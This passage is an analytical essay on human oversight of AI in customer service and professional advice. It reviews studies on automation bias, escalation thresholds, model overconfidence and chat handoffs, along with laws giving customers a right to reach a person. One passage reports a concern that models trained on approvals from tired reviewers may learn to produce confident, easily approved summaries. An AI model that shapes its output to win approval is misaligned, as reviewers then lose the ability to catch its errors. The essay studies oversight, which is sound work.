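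Models can also get worse after a firm has tested them. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied whether doctors would notice. Their 48 participants, 18 of them medical students in their final year, listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. But it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also did not match the sound.

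The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% over the four blocks. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, and in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed a change.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own answer before they see the AI's, because people tend to anchor on the first answer they see. Schlicker and colleagues had half the participants in their experiment do this, and it did not improve accuracy overall. When the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who answered first stayed about as accurate throughout, but they became less confident in them and often gave up correct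 ones.

The experiment suggests that a firm wastes a reviewer's first judgement if it invites her to revise it alone after seeing the model's answer, though one experiment with a simple yes-or-no task does not show that judging first is generally harmful. Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided this problem by hiding the AI's results from the two radiologists. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The lender could have a worker judge a sample of proposed refusals without seeing the model's recommendation, and pass any disagreement to a colleague.

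### When people make a better model worse

If reviewers often follow wrong advice and sometimes reject good advice, a firm might do better without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever did better alone, using a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

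$$g \approx \frac{\text{combined score} - \text{better single score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size g = −0.23), though they did better than people alone (g = 0.64). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

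Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same layout and equally accurate AI for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who know birds well may also be able to tell when the AI has misidentified one. The hotel reviewers had less basis for deciding when to overrule it.

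These experiments mostly predate current language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues considered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer evidence is less favourable to combinations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

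AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this second analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Still, two sets of studies with little overlap showed the same pattern.

Simple arithmetic explains why a better model makes review harder to justify. Let $e$ be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and $w$ the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

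$$e \times c > (1 - e) \times w$$

When the five reviewers glance at all 1,000 cases, they correct eight errors. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 960 correct recommendations, they add 9.6 errors and leave the results slightly worse. If they instead review the riskiest 300 cases carefully, they could wrongly change nearly 9% of the correct recommendations among them and add no more errors than they correct. If the model made only ten errors a day, reviewers glancing at every case would correct only two, and wrongly changing 0.2% of the correct recommendations would cancel that gain.

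For routine work with a reliable model, this is a strong argument for dropping the quick human check. It is weaker for refusals because it gives all errors equal weight. A worker who reviews only refusals may mistakenly grant a plan that the policy rules out, but that usually harms the customer less than a wrongful refusal.

The argument also depends on the model staying as good as it was in testing. When the AI in Schlicker and colleagues' study deteriorated, doctors prevented some of its errors even though few had noticed the change. A firm that removes reviewers therefore needs another way to detect a failing model. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect this than individual doctors, since they can track results across many patients.

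*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies of medical teams and finds that most of them reported benefits, usually on short-term measures of a single task. These results look more encouraging than those of the two meta-analyses, but they are compatible, because a doctor with AI can do better than a doctor alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so that analysis provides little evidence about reviewers who see only selected cases.

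### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's point about lost practice to AI agents, which repeatedly need permission to continue. The user stops paying close attention to what she approves, and overseeing the agent gradually damages her ability to do so.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval, and a tired reviewer will quickly approve a confident, readable summary. If the developer counts her approval as a success, later versions may produce more such summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The lender would risk this if it trained its model on every plan that workers had approved unchanged.

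The experiments on automation bias support the claim that people oversee AI badly under these conditions. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that overseeing AI reduces a person's ability. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on software developers' reports of boredom and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI rather than reviewing its work. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on lasting loss of skill. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the doctors' unaided judgement did not decline, but their confidence in it fell. The experiment was one short session, so it could not detect a slow decline, but it shows that oversight can fail even when the overseer's skill is intact.

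Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents to judge, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also argue that better explanations won't necessarily solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

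Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. That average improvement could hide the problem that concerns Mitchell and colleagues. If explanations work like the similarity scores in the face-matching experiment, they raise accuracy by persuading people to follow good advice but don't help them reject bad advice.

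Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors, do not depend on how alert the reviewer is at the time. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. A worker at the lender who knows that short reviews count against her can leave a case open while she does something else.

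They also propose specifying what an agent may do without approval, so that it asks less often. If software checks changes of payment date against the account records, the lender's workers don't need to approve them as well. They could use the time they save to call customers before refusing them a plan.

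## When and how a conversation passes from model to person

Keeping workers' time for the cases that need it requires a way to decide which conversations reach them. Escalation is the decision to move a case from the model to a person, and the handoff is the transfer itself. An escalation can start because the model is uncertain, a fixed rule covers the subject, or the customer asks for a person.

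### The cost rule for uncertainty

Let $p$ be the model's chance of making an error in a case, $q$ the person's chance, $L$ the loss an error causes and $c$ the extra cost of using a person. If the model handles the case, the expected cost is $pL$. If a person handles it, the expected cost is $c + qL$. The firm should therefore escalate when

$$pL > c + qL, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > q + \frac{c}{L}$$

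Suppose a worker at the invented lender costs £8 a case and makes errors in 3% of them. The threshold for handing over a case is then $0.03 + 8/400 = 0.05$ for a repayment plan, where an error costs £400, and $0.03 + 8/20 = 0.43$ for a question about a late fee, where an error costs £20. A model with a 10% chance of being wrong on either should pass the repayment plan to the worker but answer the fee question itself.

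As $L$ grows, $c/L$ shrinks towards zero and the threshold falls towards $q$. When errors are very costly, the rule therefore assigns the case to whoever makes fewer of them. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases and the worker in 3%, the model keeps the case whether an error costs £400 or £4 million. A lender that relied on this rule to keep refusals with its workers could lose that protection if it bought a more accurate model. To reserve a function for people permanently, a lender needs a reason that doesn't depend on who is more accurate.

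The result also depends on whose losses the lender counts. Suppose a wrong plan costs the customer £400 and the lender only £20 in administration. If the lender counts only its own loss, the threshold for passing the same plan to a person rises from 0.05 to 0.43, and the model keeps nearly every case.

$q$ should be the worker's chance of error on the case at hand, which may be well above her average. If she gets 20% of the hard plans wrong, the threshold for those is 0.22.

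A full queue also changes the calculation, because each extra case delays everyone behind it. On a busy Monday, this might raise $c$ from £8 to £40 and the threshold for a plan from 0.05 to 0.13. Workers who hurry may also make more errors. The rule then sends them fewer cases, which may minimise the total cost but makes a customer's chance of reaching a person depend on when she writes. At night, when nobody is on duty, the lender can have the model hold any hard-to-reverse decision until a worker arrives.

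### Whether models know when to escalate

The rule needs a good estimate of $p$, which the model may not have. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and the Qwen family. The four main tasks used records of real human choices, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

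The researchers usually gave the model a hint of known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half its cases, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two models from the same developer would therefore send very different numbers of cases to the same workers. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted how readily it escalated cases.

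The researchers also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on spotting toxic comments. The lender would therefore need to test a model's confidence separately for each function.

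DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to improve the decisions about whether to escalate. They told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
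| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost, it made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every task, including one absent from its training. Without the hint, this fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model had learned the calculation but not when it was likely to be wrong, so it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

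None of the eight models is a leading one in late 2026, and newer models may be better at judging themselves. The tasks were also easier than a conversation in one respect, because each gave the model a short, complete description and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched what people had decided, so a model that reproduced an unfair loan refusal was marked correct.

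The model cannot detect some errors from the conversation, such as a plan that ignores a debt the customer never mentioned. The lender could estimate the error rate better from its own records than from the model's confidence. Suppose workers call 200 customers who reported a fall in income but no serious debts, and find that 24 had the wrong plan. That 12% error rate is above the 5% threshold, so every such case should go to a worker, however confident the model is.

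### Rules about the subject

A lender that acts on that finding adopts a fixed rule, which sends every case of a certain kind to a person. Fixed rules can also cover subjects where errors are rare, for instance because a law requires a person to decide even if the customer never asks for one.

In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba used fixed categories to divide customer service chats on its shopping site Taobao between an AI agent and people. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company considered only 5.8% of 680,676 chats standard enough for the agent and gave the rest to people. Yet a person took over 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent started, so sorting by subject at the start was evidently not enough.

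The subject can change partway through a conversation, as it did when the lender's customer mentioned her cut in hours. The lender would have to apply its rules to every message, and even with fixed rules, the model would have to use judgement to recognise "they've dropped me to three days" as a fall in income.

*SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into yes-or-no questions for a language model, includes a test of escalation. The model uses the whole conversation to judge whether the case warranted a person, and only the agent's last reply to judge whether the agent connected the customer to one. The agent passes if the two answers match, so unnecessary and missed escalations both count as failures.

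A live transfer, a ticket for a human specialist, or a promise that a person will be in touch counts as escalation, but a phone number or a link to a help page does not. This distinction is sensible because a customer who is given a phone number has to start again. But the second question covers only the text of the reply, so the lender should also check that the case is in a worker's queue.

### The right to ask for a person in California

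A customer can sometimes tell that a conversation is going wrong before the model detects it, and many customers prefer to talk to a person even when it is going well. *Customer service chatbots* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) cites a paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively.

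Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) introduced AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, in January 2026. A regional branch of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, sponsored the bill. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the governor approved it on 28 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

*AB 1609* (CalMatters, 2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue and to customers whose account address is in California. It excludes services that have a free version. A business may not present its chatbot as human, and must say that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

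During business hours, the business must also give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform it uses for customer service. It then has to make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she has reached someone, the business must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and her total wait, including queues for other staff, under an hour.

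Only public prosecutors can enforce the act. The exemptions include hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, and failures caused by emergencies or outages. A business meets the good-faith duty if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply, which gives it a fairly broad defence.

Legislators had softened the bill considerably by then.

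| | Bill in March 2026 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Within 5 minutes | Good-faith effort: 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Longest single wait | 5 minutes | Good-faith effort: 15 minutes |
| Total waiting time | 10 minutes | Good-faith effort: 1 hour |
| Telephone line | Required, on the opponents' reading | Not required of firms that have none, if customers can promptly reach a person another way |
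| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation, for repeated failures | $5,000 for the first violation, $10,000 for each later one |

The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of industry groups, criticized the March version of the bill. The coalition argued that short time limits would push workers to hurry, for example when someone claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to move a pension. Checking such a claim takes time, and rushing it could help a fraudster. The coalition also objected to the cost of staffing phone lines and said online tools are often safer for checking identity.

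The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) lists the state's associations of bankers and debt collectors among the opponents, so lenders evidently expected the bill to affect them. It also quotes the trade group InternetWorks, which argued that the bill would discourage useful AI because a firm that offered a chatbot to even a few users could have to provide human support for everyone. That objection fits the April version, which applied only to firms that offered a chatbot. The final act has no such condition, so a large firm can't avoid the duty to provide human support by removing its chatbot.

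Offering appointments also answers much of the worry about rushing, since a firm can schedule a call for a quieter hour. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill did not require firms to record how long customers waited, so prosecutors would have to rely on complaints. That objection still applies, because the final act doesn't require such records either. The act also dropped an earlier requirement for a process to handle complaints about failing to reach a person.

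The act does not include the standard the Reason Foundation wanted, which would be based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or by AI. Zbur said that Californians deserve a human who can "help solve the problem", but the act defines a customer service agent as a person who provides customer service or support on the business's behalf, and does not require that person to have the authority to resolve the matter. A firm could comply by connecting a customer within 15 minutes to someone who can only repeat the policy and take a message.

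The lender's customer would gain little from such a conversation. She needs a worker who can approve reduced payments, or at least pass the request to someone who can and tell her when the answer will come.

### Rights in Europe and a proposal in New York

*Directive (EU) 2023/2673 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) covers financial services that consumers buy online or by phone. Its introduction names chatbots and automated financial advice, and says that customers should be able to reach a person free of charge during business hours. When a firm uses online tools, Article 16d, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*, gives consumers the right "to request and to obtain human intervention" before they sign a contract, but only "in justified cases" afterwards.

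The directive's introduction suggests that these cases include renewing a contract, needing more explanation of its terms, or being in major difficulty, which describes a borrower who has lost income. The person must use the same language as the pre-contract information. The firm must prove that it gave adequate explanations, but the directive sets no time limit and does not require that the person be able to change the decision. The right appears in an article about explaining contracts, so a worker who clearly explains an unaffordable loan may satisfy it.

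The directive entered into force in December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023). Member states had until 19 December 2025 to write it into national law, and the rules apply from 19 June 2026. Ireland seems to have been late, since Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* still described the right as coming soon on 3 July 2026. The article refers to shoppers speaking to someone by phone, but the right covers financial services and does not guarantee a phone call.

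Lenders also have to check which directive applies. If another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules on explaining contracts, only those rules apply. Consumer credit has a separate directive. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the revised version of that directive gives borrowers a similar right when software assesses whether they can afford a loan.

New York City's consumer protection department proposed rules for automated customer service on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that businesses would have to disclose the automation and let customers talk to a person instead. The law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, in *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, says that the rules would cover phone menus as well as AI, and that failing to disclose the automation clearly at the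 start would be a deceptive trade practice.

The proposal would also require the automated service to help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and to avoid irrelevant or incorrect answers and menus that lead nowhere. City officials call the rule the first of its kind in the country, which is doubtful for the right to reach a person, since California had enacted that right three weeks earlier. However, the standards for the chatbot's answers go further than AB 1609.

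A right to ask for a person helps customers who know they need one. The lender's customer may think her request to move a payment date is going well, so she would reach a worker only if the model or a fixed rule detected that she could no longer afford the loan.

### Why the timing of a handoff matters

Wang and colleagues compared chats started by Alibaba's AI agent with similar chats handled entirely by people. A worker supervised each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time. Software also monitored these chats for problems beyond the agent's ability and for signs of frustration.

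| What led to the handoff | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers returning within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker stepped in before the software did | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, on weak evidence | Down 0.52 |
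| No handoff | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(The study estimated chat length on a logarithmic scale. The table converts those estimates to percentages, which differ somewhat from the figures in the paper's text.)

When the agent could not handle a conversation, workers could rescue it, though this took some time. They did much worse with frustrated customers, whom the software tended to identify late in the chat. Workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier, and their customers returned less often than the frustrated ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that a handoff should happen before the customer becomes frustrated.

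This is plausible, but the experiment randomly assigned workers to the new system, not chats to early or late handoffs. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, such as the issue and the customer's history, but could not match them on how angry the customer would have become talking to a person. Workers may also have stepped in where they saw a good chance of success. Ratings fell almost as much when nobody took over, so the rise in returning customers is better evidence than the ratings that late handoffs do harm.

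Workers also sent fewer messages to frustrated customers after taking over from the agent, an average of 8.9 compared with 10.0 for customers with a technical problem. They asked frustrated customers for less information and offered them fewer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because they thought these conversations were beyond saving.

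### What a good handoff contains

A worker who takes over a chat has to re-establish a shared understanding of the problem with a customer who may already be tired of explaining it. A summary such as "customer wants a new payment date, two months in arrears" would lead her to the wrong remedy. The table shows what the lender's model could pass on instead.

| What the worker needs | Handoff for the invented customer |
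|---|---|
| The reason for the handoff | Asked to move her payment date, but her income has fallen and she may not be able to afford the loan |
| The customer's own words | Her messages about her cut in hours and the credit card, with a link to the full chat |
| Facts the model checked | £220 a month, two missed payments, £440 in arrears |
| Facts only the customer has reported | Reduced hours, and a second loan that she pays with a credit card |
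| What nobody has asked | Her new income, the size of her other debts, and her health |
| What the model has said and done | Explained the available plans, recommended none and left the payment date unchanged |
| What happens next | A named worker with authority to grant a plan will call at 10 a.m. |

Separating checked facts from reported ones keeps the worker from mistaking a customer's guess for part of her account record. The list of unasked questions shows the worker where the interview is incomplete, which a fluent summary can hide. The model can draw up that list by comparing the chat with the lender's standard questions, so it doesn't have to detect the gaps unaided.

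The customer should also see the facts and the appointment, and know whether she still has to make the payment due on the 1st. If the handoff has to wait until morning, the lender could pause automatic payment reminders overnight.

Someone also has to be responsible for the case until the call takes place. If the named worker is ill and her cases stay in her personal queue, no one will make the promised call. A shared queue with an alarm for missed appointments would avoid this.

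### How targets distort handoffs

A firm can have a sound escalation rule and still discourage its use. Suppose the lender's managers reward a high self-service rate, and the team that sets up the model treats each handoff as if it cost an extra £30. The effective $c$ rises from £8 to £38, and the threshold for a repayment plan rises from 0.05 to 0.125. A plan with a 10% chance of being wrong now stays with the model, at an expected cost of £40 instead of the £20 expected if a worker handled it.

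The self-service rate also counts customers who give up. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, remarks that a customer who disappears "looks like a win". The lender can partly correct for this by checking whether customers come back, as Alibaba does. In the Taobao experiment, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, so the end of a chat did not reliably mean that the problem was solved. This check still misses borrowers who stop writing because they have lost hope of getting help.

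PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. This makes handoffs cheaper for the firms that buy its software, which should lead them to escalate more. But Zendesk loses its fee on those conversations, so it also has a reason to design AI that hands over less.

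Targets can also affect the worker who receives the case. Alibaba normally paid its workers per chat, with a bonus for quality, but in the experiment it paid by volume alone for chats suitable for the agent. A worker who spent twenty minutes calming a frustrated customer earned no more for that chat than one who closed it in five. This gave workers little reason to persist with difficult chats, though it cannot by itself explain why they tried harder on technical problems, since Alibaba paid for those in the same way. The lender would create the same problem if it judged workers by cases closed per hour and sent them the longest and angriest chats.

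## Four ways of sharing customer and advisory work, and their results

A handoff moves one conversation to a person partway through. A firm can also decide in advance which part of every case a person will do. Firms and researchers have tried four such arrangements. In the first, a person does all the talking while a model makes suggestions. In the second, a model interviews the customer and a person makes the decision. In the third, a model interviews the customer and drafts advice that a professional must approve. In the fourth, a model acts alone within set limits while people check some of its cases.

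### The person talks and the model suggests

At the invented lender, the customer would write to a worker. A model would read each message as it arrived and suggest a reply or question, which the worker could send, change or ignore. Nothing would reach the customer unless the worker sent it.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied this arrangement in technical support for business customers. The company gave its workers the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. An early version of the study covered 5,179 workers, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of AI in product management. With the assistant, customers' messages became more positive and fewer workers quit. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that workers with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues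 per hour.

Newer and less skilled workers gained the most from the assistant, while the most skilled saw no significant difference. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) suggests that the assistant spread better workers' habits to everyone else. The best workers would then gain little, because the suggestions mostly resembled what they already did.

*Generative AI in Action* also reports less encouraging results from a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. The AI improved how workers dealt with customers, but it did not improve the resolution of customers' problems, and it disrupted the top performers' work. Both studies can be right, because a worker who handles more chats in an hour resolves more issues even if she solves the same share of customers' problems. The lender should therefore measure both issues resolved per hour and the share of customers whose problems are solved, since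 a quick and pleasant chat can still end in the wrong repayment plan.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested what people do when a suggestion is wrong, which neither earlier result shows. In the study, 13 family doctors in Madrid each spoke to 20 simulated patients, played by a voice version of GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, another AI system transcribed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions and examinations to consider. The doctor could ignore all of it. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other doctors judged them without knowing whether the AI had helped.

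After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's three choices in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was correct in 57.0% with the AI and 47.8% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the AI took about 35 seconds (11%) longer.

The system also generated suggestions in the unaided consultations but didn't show them to the doctor. These consultations provide a baseline, because a doctor and an AI can make the same mistake independently. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched one the AI had rated highly likely.

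| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw the suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Doctor did not see it | 47 of 73 (64%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Seeing the AI's suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 16 points when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy seems to have improved because the AI was right more often than not. These are unadjusted figures from a small study, and the effect of wrong suggestions was not statistically significant by itself. But they suggest that doctors' freedom to ignore the AI gave patients little protection from its errors.

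Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the AI helped doctors greatly with the hardest quarter of cases and made them slightly worse on the easiest. I give this little weight, because they defined a hard case as one that the unaided doctors in the same study got wrong. If every unaided doctor happened to get a case right, doctors with the AI could only equal them or do worse.

The study also favours the AI because the doctors could not look anything up, although they can at work, and because the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Doctors with the AI did about as well as the AI alone, but the margin of error was wide, so the study cannot show whether the doctor's judgement added anything to the diagnosis once the AI had heard the conversation.

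### The model interviews and a person decides

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested the second arrangement on real job applicants. Their partner was PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The process had four steps:

1. A recruiter or an AI voice system interviewed the applicant, usually for 10 to 20 minutes, using the same guide of up to 14 topics.
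2. The applicant took a standardised test of language and analytical skills.
3. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores.
4. The recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

The AI identified itself at the start of the call and told the applicant that a person would make the decision. The applicant could end the interview, and the AI could not hire anyone.

The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. The AI interviewed 40,103, recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the remaining 13,396 could choose either.

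| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month later | 46 | 54 |

Most of the firm's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 48% predicted that applicants interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13% predicted they would be more likely to. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

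The retention figures matter more than the offers because recruiters knew who had conducted each interview and might simply have been more generous to applicants they had not met. Generosity alone would tend to bring in people who soon left, but the firm gained about eight lasting workers per 1,000 applicants. Some may have been suitable people whom recruiters would have rejected after interviewing them. Others may have gone to competitors if not for the AI interviews, which took place much sooner.

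#### What the recruiter saw

The recruiter had the full transcript, the audio recording and the test scores, which is much more than a summary. This may explain why the results were no worse when somebody else asked the questions. Recruiters who conducted an interview themselves also reviewed it and made the decision.

Recruiters scored AI interviews slightly higher than interviews by recruiters, with averages of 2.01 and 1.90 on a three-point scale. But among applicants who came to the firm's offices, they gave the interview score less weight if the AI had asked the questions. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a recruiter's interview and by about 7 after an AI interview. After AI interviews, recruiters relied more on the language test. They seem to have trusted a conversation less when they had not taken part in it.

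Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. This may be partly because recruiters much more often ended an interview early when the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the office. When the AI asked the questions, more of the decisions about applicants moved from the interview to the review afterwards.

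eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one conducted by a person. Jabarian and Henkel also found that the queue moved from scheduling interviews to evaluating them. If the lender let a model question customers all night but employed the same number of reviewers, customers could explain their situations sooner but would then have to wait for an answer.

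A firm can also show less to the person who decides. *Better Together* (2025) describes hiring experiments in which an AI interviewed candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and wrote the recruiter a report on their skills. Recruiters who received the report chose candidates with weaker résumés but stronger skills by the AI's assessment. The report clearly influenced them, but it contained the AI's judgement of the candidate as well as the candidate's answers. Only about a quarter of the people invited to the interview completed it, so most candidates had no report.

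#### Who chose the AI, and who dropped out

When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. Most people in the Ipsos poll preferred a human, but these applicants may have chosen the AI because it could interview them at once. The way the firm asked may also have mattered. Among people who applied remotely, 82% of those who made a choice picked the AI, and the AI called anyone who had not answered the invitation. At the firm's offices, where a recruiter asked in person, the figure was 69%.

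Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average. If the lender offered the same choice, customers who chose the model might differ from the rest in ways that affect their cases, so the lender could not judge the model by comparing the two groups' results.

In the interviews assigned to the AI, 5% of applicants stopped because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. Applicants rated the AI as less natural than recruiters but otherwise similar. In the survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter, although only 14% of the people invited completed the survey.

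*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants. He took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

The larger gap for the lender is that the researchers measured success only among the people the firm hired. More than 90% of applicants in both groups received no offer, and nobody knows how well they would have done. The lender is most concerned about the customers it refuses, who correspond to the applicants the experiment did not follow.

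### The model drafts and a clinician approves

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, gave the model more of the work but delayed its effect. Their system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical AI that takes a patient's history without giving her individual advice. Each case proceeds as follows:

1. One part of the system questions the patient by text. A separate part checks every reply before she sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or recommendation.
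2. The system summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct it.
3. It writes a medical note with a likely diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A doctor sees the note, the draft and the full transcript side by side. She can approve the message, edit it or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The doctor does not need to be present during the conversation, but the patient gets no diagnosis until the doctor acts. When one actor playing a patient asked whether her symptoms could be cancer, the system acknowledged her worry and replied that it could not discuss particular possibilities.

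The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. For comparison, early-career doctors took histories and wrote notes under the same restrictions. So did a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who in America often work under a doctor's supervision. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

| Share of cases | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
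|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Independent doctors rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The comparison probably underrates the clinicians, because they had no training in this unusual way of working and doctors normally form a diagnosis and discuss it as they talk. The evaluator did not find that g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice in any of its cases. Judgements about advice are also uncertain, because only one evaluator rated each case, and when three people rated earlier conversations turn by turn, they agreed only 80% of the time.

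#### What the approval cost and changed

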